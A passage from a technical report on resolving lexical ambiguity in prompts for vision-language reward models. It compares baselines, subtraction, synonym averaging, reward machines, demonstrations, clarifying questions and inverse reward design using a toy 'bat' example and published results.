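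The best answer to this objection is that a person can inspect a written sense, just as they can inspect D&A's written criterion. Anyone who reads the line about fruit preserve will notice the mistake at once. An engineer with one prompt will probably read it, but a team that generates thousands of prompts may check only a sample. Reading the prompt also shows only what it means to a person, so the engineer still needs the sample frames to find out what the reward model does with it.

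### A second prompt as a baseline

The engineer could also leave the goal prompt alone and add a second prompt that names the animal. Goal-baseline regularisation already has room for one. At full strength ($\alpha = 1$), its formula becomes

$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac12\left\|\text{proj}_L\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\right\|^2$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ is the frame's embedding, $\mathbf{g}$ is the goal prompt's, and $L$ is the line through the goal and baseline embeddings. The formula moves each frame to the nearest point on the line and rewards it for landing close to $\mathbf{g}$.

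With the ambiguous prompt (0.6, 0.8) as the goal and the animal (0, 1) as the baseline, the toy frame is already on the line through the two points, 0.63 away from the goal. The baseball-bat frame projects to a point 0.63 away on the other side of the goal, so both frames get a reward of $1 - \tfrac12(0.63)^2 = 0.8$. A frame with both objects projects to a point only 0.13 away and gets 0.99.

So the toy loses its advantage, but the baseball bat only ties with it. Under the formula, a frame that matches the ambiguous prompt still scores highest, and one that overshoots it towards the baseball bat loses as much as one that falls equally short. The two tie exactly only because of the numbers in this example. If the prompt leaned further towards the animal, the toy would still win.

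This example uses invented vectors. Rocamonde and colleagues meant the baseline to be a neutral description, such as "a humanoid robot", not the name of an unwanted sense. In their kneeling task, some regularisation brought the rewards closer to human labels, especially with smaller CLIP models. Most intermediate strengths worked better than no regularisation or full strength.

A master's thesis by Lundgren (2025), *Shaping Rewards with Temporal Information to Guide Reinforcement Learning*, provides a little evidence about more specific baselines. Lundgren trained a simulated robot arm on six tasks, four times each, with two kinds of baseline. The neutral baseline, "robot arm beside table", gave an average success rate of 49.0%. Baselines that described the unfinished task, such as "closed door", gave 41.9%, slightly below the 44.5% without regularisation.

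The result is a weak reason to keep the baseline neutral. A closed door is a starting state rather than another sense of a word. The agents also received a reward for real success and began with 50 stored successes, and the specific baseline did better on two of the six tasks.

### Subtracting the unwanted outcome

Subtraction makes better use of the second prompt. *VLM-RL* (2024), a method for training simulated cars, scores each frame against a wanted outcome and an unwanted one:

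$$R(s) = \tfrac12\cos(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{g}) - \tfrac12\cos(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{n})$$

where $\mathbf{n}$ is the embedding of the unwanted outcome. Applied to the bats, with the animal as $\mathbf{n}$, this puts the baseball bat first.

| What the arm holds | Goal prompt only | Animal as baseline | Animal subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseball bat | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Toy | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
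| Both | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

Subtraction could also solve the problem of the easily reached toy. Holding the toy for 40 steps would earn −4, while holding the baseball bat for 10 steps would earn 3. Real scores may not fall this neatly on either side of zero, so the engineer would have to check the scores of sample frames.

For driving, the prompt for the desired outcome was "the road is clear with no car accidents" and the one for the undesired outcome was "two cars have collided with each other on the road". Each version below was trained three times and tested on ten routes.

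| Prompts used | Routes completed successfully | Average collision speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wanted outcome only | 75% | 1.47 km/h |
| Unwanted outcome only | 77% | 0.94 km/h |
| Both | 93% | 0.02 km/h |

The reward also used the car's speed, heading and position in the lane, so these success rates aren't due to the prompts alone. The comparison between the three versions is still fair because all of them used these measurements.

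Part of the gain may come from cancelling an unwanted meaning. The wanted prompt mentions car accidents, and CLIP handles "no" badly, so a picture of an accident may match that prompt quite well. Subtracting the collision prompt would remove some of that match, just as subtracting the animal does for "bat". *VLM-RL* doesn't test this explanation.

A second prompt is also useless if the model can't recognize the outcome the prompt describes. In a recorded side collision in *VLM-RL*, the largest CLIP model's score fell sharply to −0.14, while the smallest model's stayed around −0.02.

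In *LORD*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024) wrote a prompt only for the unwanted outcome, a collision. They argue that "drive safely" is too ambiguous for a reward model because there are endless ways to drive safely, while a collision is easy to picture. Their reward is one minus the similarity to the collision prompt. By this report's definitions, "safely" is closer to underspecified than lexically ambiguous. The table gives the share of 17 test drives that had no crash when the model scored still images.

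| Reward | Training traffic | Heavier traffic | Heaviest traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity to "White car drives safely." | 71% | 47% | 29% |
| Distance from "White car collides with a blue car." | 100% | 88% | 65% |
| The same reward at every step, with no prompt | 100% | 88% | 53% |

The collision prompt clearly beat the safety prompt, but a constant reward for staying on the road did almost as well as the collision prompt. In the heaviest traffic, those two differed by two drives out of 17. The still-image results therefore mainly show that the safety prompt was harmful. With video instead of still images, the collision prompt reached 82% in the heaviest traffic, which is better evidence that the prompt itself helped.

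A prompt that describes only an unwanted outcome doesn't tell the agent what to do. When *VLM-RL* tested Ye and colleagues' reward in a more realistic simulator, the car averaged 0.17 km/h and completed no routes. An arm rewarded only for avoiding the toy could likewise earn full reward with an empty gripper. *DriveMind* (2025) makes the opposite criticism of goal-baseline regularisation, saying that without a prompt for an unwanted outcome, the method may reward ambiguous or unsafe states that partly match the goal.

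In the two-bat example, subtracting the animal prompt's score may also lower the score of frames where the arm holds the baseball bat, because the toy is still in view. The arm could then earn a higher reward by knocking the toy off the table or hiding it from the camera. The engineer should add frames showing both cases to the samples in step 4.

### Averaging over synonyms

Another way to weaken an unwanted sense is to write several prompts with different words for the same object and average their embeddings. For example, "bat" and "club" can both mean an object for hitting a ball, but "bat" can also mean an animal and "club" a place to dance.

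Suppose each of $n$ prompts has a component of 0.6 along the shared sense and 0.8 along a different sense of its own. The average is

$$\bar{\mathbf{v}} = 0.6\,\mathbf{e}_{\text{shared}} + \frac{0.8}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{e}_k$$

where the vectors $\mathbf{e}$ have length 1 and are at right angles. The shared sense keeps its full weight and each of the others shrinks. With two prompts, the animal's component falls to 0.4 and the baseball bat scores higher than the toy. Holding both objects still scores highest until there are four prompts.

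The averaging does not slow training, because the program computes the average once and then compares each frame with a single vector. This ranks the frames in the same order as scoring them against every prompt and averaging the scores.

The method fails when the synonyms also have the unwanted sense. "Chicken", "hen" and "fowl" can all mean a live bird or its meat, so averaging them would keep both senses. Averaging over sentence templates has the same weakness, because every template contains the ambiguous word.

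Loose synonyms cause a different error. The average of "bat", "club" and "stick" might describe any long object for hitting things, so a broom handle could score well. The engineer also has to know the intended sense to choose synonyms, and it may then be easier to write "baseball bat".

Ogezi and colleagues provide the closest evidence, though they averaged descriptions instead of synonyms. With a single template, CLIP classified 72.4% of ImageNet images correctly. Averaging 50 descriptions per class raised this to 77.3%, and adding 20 that contrasted similar classes raised it to 78.5%. A language model wrote the descriptions for the intended sense, so the gain doesn't come from averaging alone.

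Taking the lowest score instead of the average would be stricter. With the vectors for "bat" and "club", the baseball bat scores 0.6 under both prompts. The toy scores 0.8 under "bat" but 0 under "club", so its lowest score is 0. Holding both objects has a lowest score of 0.42, so two prompts are enough to put the baseball bat first. But in a real model, one prompt may produce lower scores than another for every frame, and that prompt would determine the reward unless the engineer rescaled the scores.

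### Splitting the goal into simple statements

A longer task can contain several ambiguities. In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), a language model splits the task description into propositions, which are short statements that are either true or false of an image. It also arranges the propositions in a reward machine, a diagram of stages with rules for moving from one to the next. A vision-language model then decides which propositions are true of each image.

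For "pick up the bat, then put it in the box", the propositions might be "the gripper is holding the bat" and "the bat is in the box". The machine would start in a waiting stage, move to the next stage when the first proposition became true, and finish when the second did. The vision-language model doesn't have to store earlier events because the machine records the current stage.

The labels can be wrong, so the program keeps a probability for each stage. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the arm has just picked up the baseball bat. The model says "true" in 90% of frames where the arm is holding it and in 5% of frames where it isn't. After one "true", the probability of being in the second stage is

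$$\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9 + 0.9\times 0.05} \approx 0.67$$

If reaching that stage pays 1, the agent receives 0.67 for now.

Parac and colleagues estimate these error rates from recordings with correct labels. This could reveal an ambiguous word. If the recordings included the toy and only the baseball bat was labeled as a match, every "true" for the toy would count as an error. The engineer would notice an error rate of 40% instead of 5%, and the probability after one "true" would fall from 67% to 20%.

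That protection wouldn't last, because the program treats the errors in successive frames as independent, while a model that labels the toy a bat will probably do so in every frame. If the arm keeps its grip once it has picked something up, three such labels in a row raise the probability to 71%.

In tests on a simulated robot arm, the method did much better than rewards that score the whole task at once. The middle column gives the best result among two such rewards and an agent that copied recorded behaviour.

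| Task | Best of the other methods | RM-VLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open the drawer and the window | 73% | 98% |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 6% | 87% |
| Close the drawer and window, then lock both | 10% | 53% |

In these tests, experts wrote the propositions and reward machines. Parac and colleagues tested the language model's versions separately. The model included every necessary proposition each time. Of its 120 reward machines, 114 were equivalent to the experts' and the other six were malformed.

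On the third task, success rose from 53% to 97% when correct labels came from the simulator instead of the images. The vision-language model had the most trouble recognising a closed drawer and window. Parac and colleagues write that the method works best when propositions describe visually unambiguous states.

Splitting a goal exposes ambiguities of structure and order. For "a robot arm touching the box with the bat", the person splitting the goal has to write either "the bat is touching the box" or "the bat is in the box". For "put the cube in the drawer and open the window", the reward machine must either require one order or allow both. An engineer can read these choices before training.

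Rewriting a goal as propositions can leave its lexical ambiguity in place. "The gripper is holding the bat" is as ambiguous as the original prompt, and "the drawer is open" still doesn't specify how far. Since *RM-VLM* shares propositions between tasks, one badly worded proposition could affect every task that uses it. The engineer would therefore need to apply the five steps to each proposition. The labelled recordings could supply the sample frames, provided some show the arm holding the toy.

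## Using the scene, demonstrations and questions to settle the meaning

A program that rewrites prompts has to guess which sense the author meant when the prompt doesn't show it. It can do better with a picture of the table, a recording of someone doing the task, or an answer from the engineer.

### What the scene can settle

If the baseball bat is the only bat on the table, a program that checks the camera image can replace "a bat" with "the baseball bat". If both objects are there, the image doesn't show which one the engineer meant, but it does show the toy that the engineer forgot about. If someone has borrowed the baseball bat and left the toy, the program will wrongly choose the toy.

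In *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction*, Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues (2025) present AmbResVLM, a model that compares an instruction with a camera image before the robot moves. They fine-tuned Molmo-7B, an open vision-language model that can point to objects in a picture, to work through four steps.

1. List the objects that the instruction mentions.
2. Decide whether the instruction is ambiguous in this scene, and explain why.
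3. If it is, write a question for the user.
4. Use the answer to update the list, and give the position of each object in the image.

They tested AmbResVLM on a real robot with three tasks, such as placing a cup on a tray. The robot's policy had learned each task from five demonstrations and needed the positions of the relevant objects. In one condition AmbResVLM supplied these positions, and in the other an image-matching method looked for objects like those in the demonstrations. Each task had 20 episodes per condition, and the table averages the three tasks.

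| Objects in the scene | Image matching | AmbResVLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All clearly different | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Extra objects of the same colour | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Extra objects of the same kind | 76.7% | 95.0% |
| Extra objects of the same kind, and the user wants one of them | 10.0% | 96.7% |
| All conditions | 69.6% | 97.1% |

Nearly four fifths of the overall gain comes from the condition where the user wants one of the extra objects, such as a yellow cup when the demonstrations used a blue one. The image-matching method cannot receive that request, so the comparison mostly shows the value of being able to tell the robot which object to use.

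AmbResVLM was much worse at detecting ambiguity. On photographs of an office and a kitchen, it flagged 78% of the ambiguous instructions, but only 48% of the instructions it flagged were ambiguous. Chisari and colleagues balanced their dataset between clear and ambiguous instructions. If the test half was balanced too, the model asked about roughly 85% of the clear instructions, a higher rate than for the ambiguous ones. Asking every time would then have given a better F1 score (0.67 against 0.59), a measure that combines the two kinds of error.

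These tests also concern which cup the user means, and "cup" has the same sense throughout. A model trained to look for several similar objects might not notice that a wooden club and a rubber animal both fit the word "bat". Looking up the word's senses first, as in the five-step procedure, could help. The robot's policy learned by imitation, so the 97.1% doesn't show how well a reward based on the clarified instruction would work once an agent optimised it.

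A gesture can supply what the words leave out. Lu, Xiao and Hsu (2026), in *MIGU*, combine an instruction with the direction in which a person points. A vision-language model gives each candidate object $h$ a confidence score $c_h$ based on the words and the image. A geometric model then estimates how likely the observed direction $g$ would be if the person meant a point $x$ on that object. The probability of each object is

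$$b(h) \propto c_h \max_{x \in h} p(g \mid x)$$

If the words fit both bats equally well but the gesture's direction is four times as likely for the baseball bat, the baseball bat gets a probability of 0.8. On 100 real scenes, this method beat every alternative Lu and colleagues tried. But they did not calibrate the model's confidence scores, so a very high score for one sense of a word could outweigh the gesture.

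### What a demonstration adds

A demonstration can show what an instruction leaves out, and *Masked IRL* learns a reward from both. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. In the paper's experiments, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Someone guides the arm along a path and says only "Stay away".

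1. The program computes the shortest path between the same start and end points.
2. GPT-5 receives the instruction, a description of the scene and both paths as lists of positions. It looks for a complete instruction that would explain the difference between the paths. If the person's path bends around the laptop, the result might be "Stay away from the laptop". If several explanations fit, the model returns all of them.
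3. GPT-4o marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for the completed instruction. Here, these are the positions of the gripper and the laptop.
4. A network learns the reward from the demonstrations and the completed instructions, with a penalty for depending on the other numbers.

The penalty works by adding random noise to one irrelevant number at a time. Let $m_j$ be 1 if number $j$ matters and 0 otherwise, and let $s^{(j)}$ be the state $s$ with noise added to that number. The training loss is

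$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRL}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)}\mid l)-r(s\mid l)\big|\Big]$$

The first term makes the demonstrated paths likely under the learned reward $r$ for instruction $l$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a penalty, the network can still use a number that GPT-4o wrongly marked as irrelevant if the demonstrations support it strongly enough. Deleting the marked numbers would be simpler, but a single wrong mark could then leave the reward with no information about the laptop.

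The test of ambiguous instructions covered six preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Some instructions left out the object ("Stay close") and others left out the relation ("Table"). GPT-5 suggested an average of only 1.12 completions per instruction, and its suggestions included the right one 76.4% of the time. The completed instructions also helped GPT-4o choose the relevant numbers. Its F1 score rose from 0.670 to 0.783, compared with 0.882 for instructions that were clear from the start.

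The researchers then checked how often the learned reward picked the better of two paths on new preferences. Masked IRL with completed instructions was right 21.4% more often than a standard method trained on the ambiguous instructions. That figure overstates the benefit of resolving the ambiguity, because the standard method also lacked the penalty. The completed instructions also came from the most accurate of five GPT-5 runs.

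Other results came from tests with clear instructions. In simulation, the standard method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL. On a real robot arm, the paths Masked IRL chose fell short of the best available path by 44.8% less than the standard method's. The arm test used the reward only to choose among existing paths. An agent trained on the same reward could find paths unlike any in the data, where the reward might be badly wrong.

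A recording of the arm lifting the baseball bat while the toy lies next to it would show which object the engineer means. If the toy isn't in the recording, any bat might do. Similarly, a demonstration of "stay away" may look no different from the shortest path if that path already passes far from the laptop.

Recording a demonstration to show which kind of bat is meant takes more work than typing "baseball". Demonstrations are more useful for details that are hard to put into words, such as how far to open a drawer.

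### Learning to ask

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach an agent to ask questions. In its task, Ask-to-Act, a user tells a simulated household robot to "bring the cup" when the home contains several cups. The robot has to explore the home and work out which cup the user wants. It can ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, location or size, and a language model that has been given the right cup answers as the user.

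The agent receives this reward at each step:

$$r_t = 10\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{success}} + 2.5\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{subgoal}} + q\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{useful question}} - 0.05\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{over budget}} - 0.01$$

A question is useful if it helps identify the right cup. The value $q$ is 1 divided by the number of questions the task requires, so asking all of them earns 1 in total. Before training, the language model Llama 3 wrote the subgoals and the best sequences of questions for each task, using a full description of the home and the target object.

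Ramrakhya and colleagues tested the agents in homes they hadn't seen in training. The harder tasks also required more questions than the training tasks. For example, the agent had to distinguish between four cups instead of two.

| Training | Success, familiar kinds of task | Success, harder tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for success | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for subgoals | 34.9% | 16.5% |
| Full reward, but the agent can't ask questions | 33.7% | 22.4% |
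| Imitation of automatically generated examples | 48.2% | 34.1% |
| Full reward | 89.8% | 65.2% |

An agent that picked a cup at random and then carried it perfectly would succeed 37.3% and 23.7% of the time, so the agent that couldn't ask did no better than guessing. The agent rewarded only for success never learned to ask, probably because it succeeded too rarely by chance to discover that questions help.

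The agent with the full reward asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary on the familiar kinds of task. The size of the rewards may explain this. Once the agent exceeds its question budget, each extra question lowers the reward by about 0.06, including the step penalty, while success adds 10. An extra question can therefore be worthwhile even if it raises the chance of success by less than one percentage point.

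Ask-to-Act used a program to compute the reward from the correct cup's identity, so the reward was unambiguous. If the engineer trained an arm with a CLIP reward for "a robot arm holding a bat", asking which bat was meant wouldn't increase the arm's reward, because the answer wouldn't change the prompt's vector.

For a question to help, the answer has to change the reward. Rocamonde and colleagues left room for this when they proposed dialogue with the user for complex tasks. Their general formula is

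$$R(s) = \text{VLM}(l, \psi(s), c)$$

where $l$ is the goal prompt, $\psi(s)$ is the picture of state $s$, and $c$ is optional text that could come from a conversation. The answer "the baseball bat" could go into $c$. Their experiments used CLIP without this extra text, so they didn't test the idea.

If several objects fit the prompt, the robot in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) asks about the attribute that most reduces its uncertainty, and repeats this until one object is left. With four equally likely objects, a yes-or-no question that splits them evenly provides 1 bit of information, while a three-to-one split provides about 0.81. If two attributes are equally informative, the robot asks about the one that people notice more easily. For the two bats, asking "Is it made of wood?" would be enough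 to tell which one is meant.

### Keeping several readings open

If nobody is available to answer, the agent can consider several readings instead of committing to one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass, but doesn't think of lava. On maps without lava, a reward that ignores lava and one that heavily penalises it produce the same behaviour, so the robot should consider both plausible when it first encounters lava.

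Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote for features such as grass and dirt, and $w^*$ the weights the designer really wants. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid \xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)]\big)$$

where $\tilde M$ is the training environment, $\pi$ is the robot's way of choosing a path $\xi$, $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features along the path, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. So a designer is likely to write weights that lead to good results in the training environment. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$.

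On small grid maps, robots that planned cautiously with these probabilities avoided lava better than robots that followed the written reward literally. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robots faced a harder inference problem because the designer's reward then depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the raw measurements.

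The same reasoning applies if the engineer has only tried the prompt "a robot arm holding a bat" with the baseball bat on the table. "A baseball bat" and "any bat" would have trained the same behaviour there, so a good result doesn't show which one the engineer meant. The wording gives some further evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to how listeners consider what else a speaker could have said. An engineer who wanted the toy would probably have written "toy bat", so the baseball bat is the more likely reading.

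Suppose the prompt refers to the baseball bat (reading A) with probability 0.7 and the toy (reading B) with probability 0.3. The arm can hold the baseball bat alone, which satisfies only A, or hold both objects, which satisfies each reading to a degree of 0.6 because the second object gets in the way.

| What the arm holds | Reward under A | Reward under B | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
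| Baseball bat | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that maximises the average picks up the baseball bat, and one that maximises the worst case picks up both, which neither reading asks for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the worst case because maximising the average is the same as following a single averaged reward, which ignores how uncertain the agent is. They also note that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar things whether they are bad, like lava, or good, like a giant pot of gold.

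The worst case also depends on how the rewards are scaled. Adding 1 to every reward under B wouldn't change which outcome has the higher average. But the worst case would become 1 for the baseball bat alone and stay at 0.6 for both, so the cautious agent would switch to the baseball bat. Taking the lowest CLIP score over several prompts has the same weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solve this by measuring each reward relative to a reference point. In their tests, the average features from the training environment worked best.

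*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the cautious policy as one that seeks rewards with low variance across the plausible reward functions. Low variance alone isn't enough in the two-bat example, because an empty gripper earns 0 under both readings and so has no variance.

Asking is often better than either compromise. In MIGU, the robot compares the value of acting now with the expected value of acting after one yes-or-no answer, minus the cost $C$ of the question. If success is worth 1, the robot asks when

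$$\sum_y P(y)\max_h P(h\mid y) - C > \max_h P(h)$$

where $y$ is the answer and $h$ is a reading. With the two bats, a correct answer leaves only one reading, so the left side is $1 - C$ and the right side is 0.7. The question is worth asking if it costs less than 0.3. For the cautious agent, which would otherwise settle for 0.6, the limit is 0.4.

The rule assumes that the robot understands the answer. AmbResVLM interpreted answers correctly only 75% of the time on the real photographs. If the arm had the same success rate and received no reward when it misunderstood, the expected reward from asking would be 0.75 before subtracting the penalty for asking, and the limit would fall from 0.3 to 0.05.

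For a reward model, the best time to ask what an ambiguous prompt means is before training, because one answer then applies to the whole run. Asking takes little effort compared with a training run that a wrong guess could waste entirely.

A designer can also answer questions about outcomes other than the best one. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) give the example of Alice, who wants a program to buy her cheap flights without stops. Her reward function doesn't account for overnight flights because the best flight in the training data happened to leave by day. Their method asks Alice to choose between two reward functions, one that would lead the program to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. Her choice shows how much she dislikes flying overnight.

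The method selects the question whose answer is expected to give the most information about the true reward. In tests with simulated designers, it led to better decisions in new environments than the original inverse reward design. Even randomly chosen small questions outperformed the original after about five answers. In the bat example, a useful question might be whether the arm should pick up the toy or nothing if it can't reach the baseball bat.

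Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, apply similar ideas to a vision-language model that judges outcomes, much as a reward model does. A robot's policy proposes ten sequences of actions, another model predicts their results, and a vision-language model describes those results in words. The judge then lists the possible intentions $\theta$ behind the instruction $l$ and rates each result $y$ under each of them:

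$$P(y\mid l) = \sum_\theta P(y\mid\theta)\,P(\theta\mid l)$$

For the instruction "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", this approach still allows for a left-handed user, even if all ten proposals use the right-hand hole. With an ordinary prompt, the judge was far too confident that the user meant the right-hand hole.

The program keeps every result with a probability above a threshold. Yuan and colleagues set the threshold using 80 labelled examples, so that the program should keep all acceptable results at least 85% of the time. If one result remains, the robot acts, and if several remain, it asks the user. If the judge rejects every proposal, the robot asks a person to correct its movements.

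In a task where the robot put a cup into one of two bins, an earlier judge without a calibrated threshold raised success by 45 percentage points for clear instructions but only 15 for ambiguous ones. Asking questions raised success for ambiguous instructions by another 15 points, or about three trials, since each task had only 20 ambiguous instructions.

The 85% guarantee holds only for situations similar to the labelled examples. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate the judge after they improve the robot's policy, because the new policy proposes different actions. In reinforcement learning the policy changes throughout training, so a judge that supplied the reward would need to be recalibrated repeatedly.
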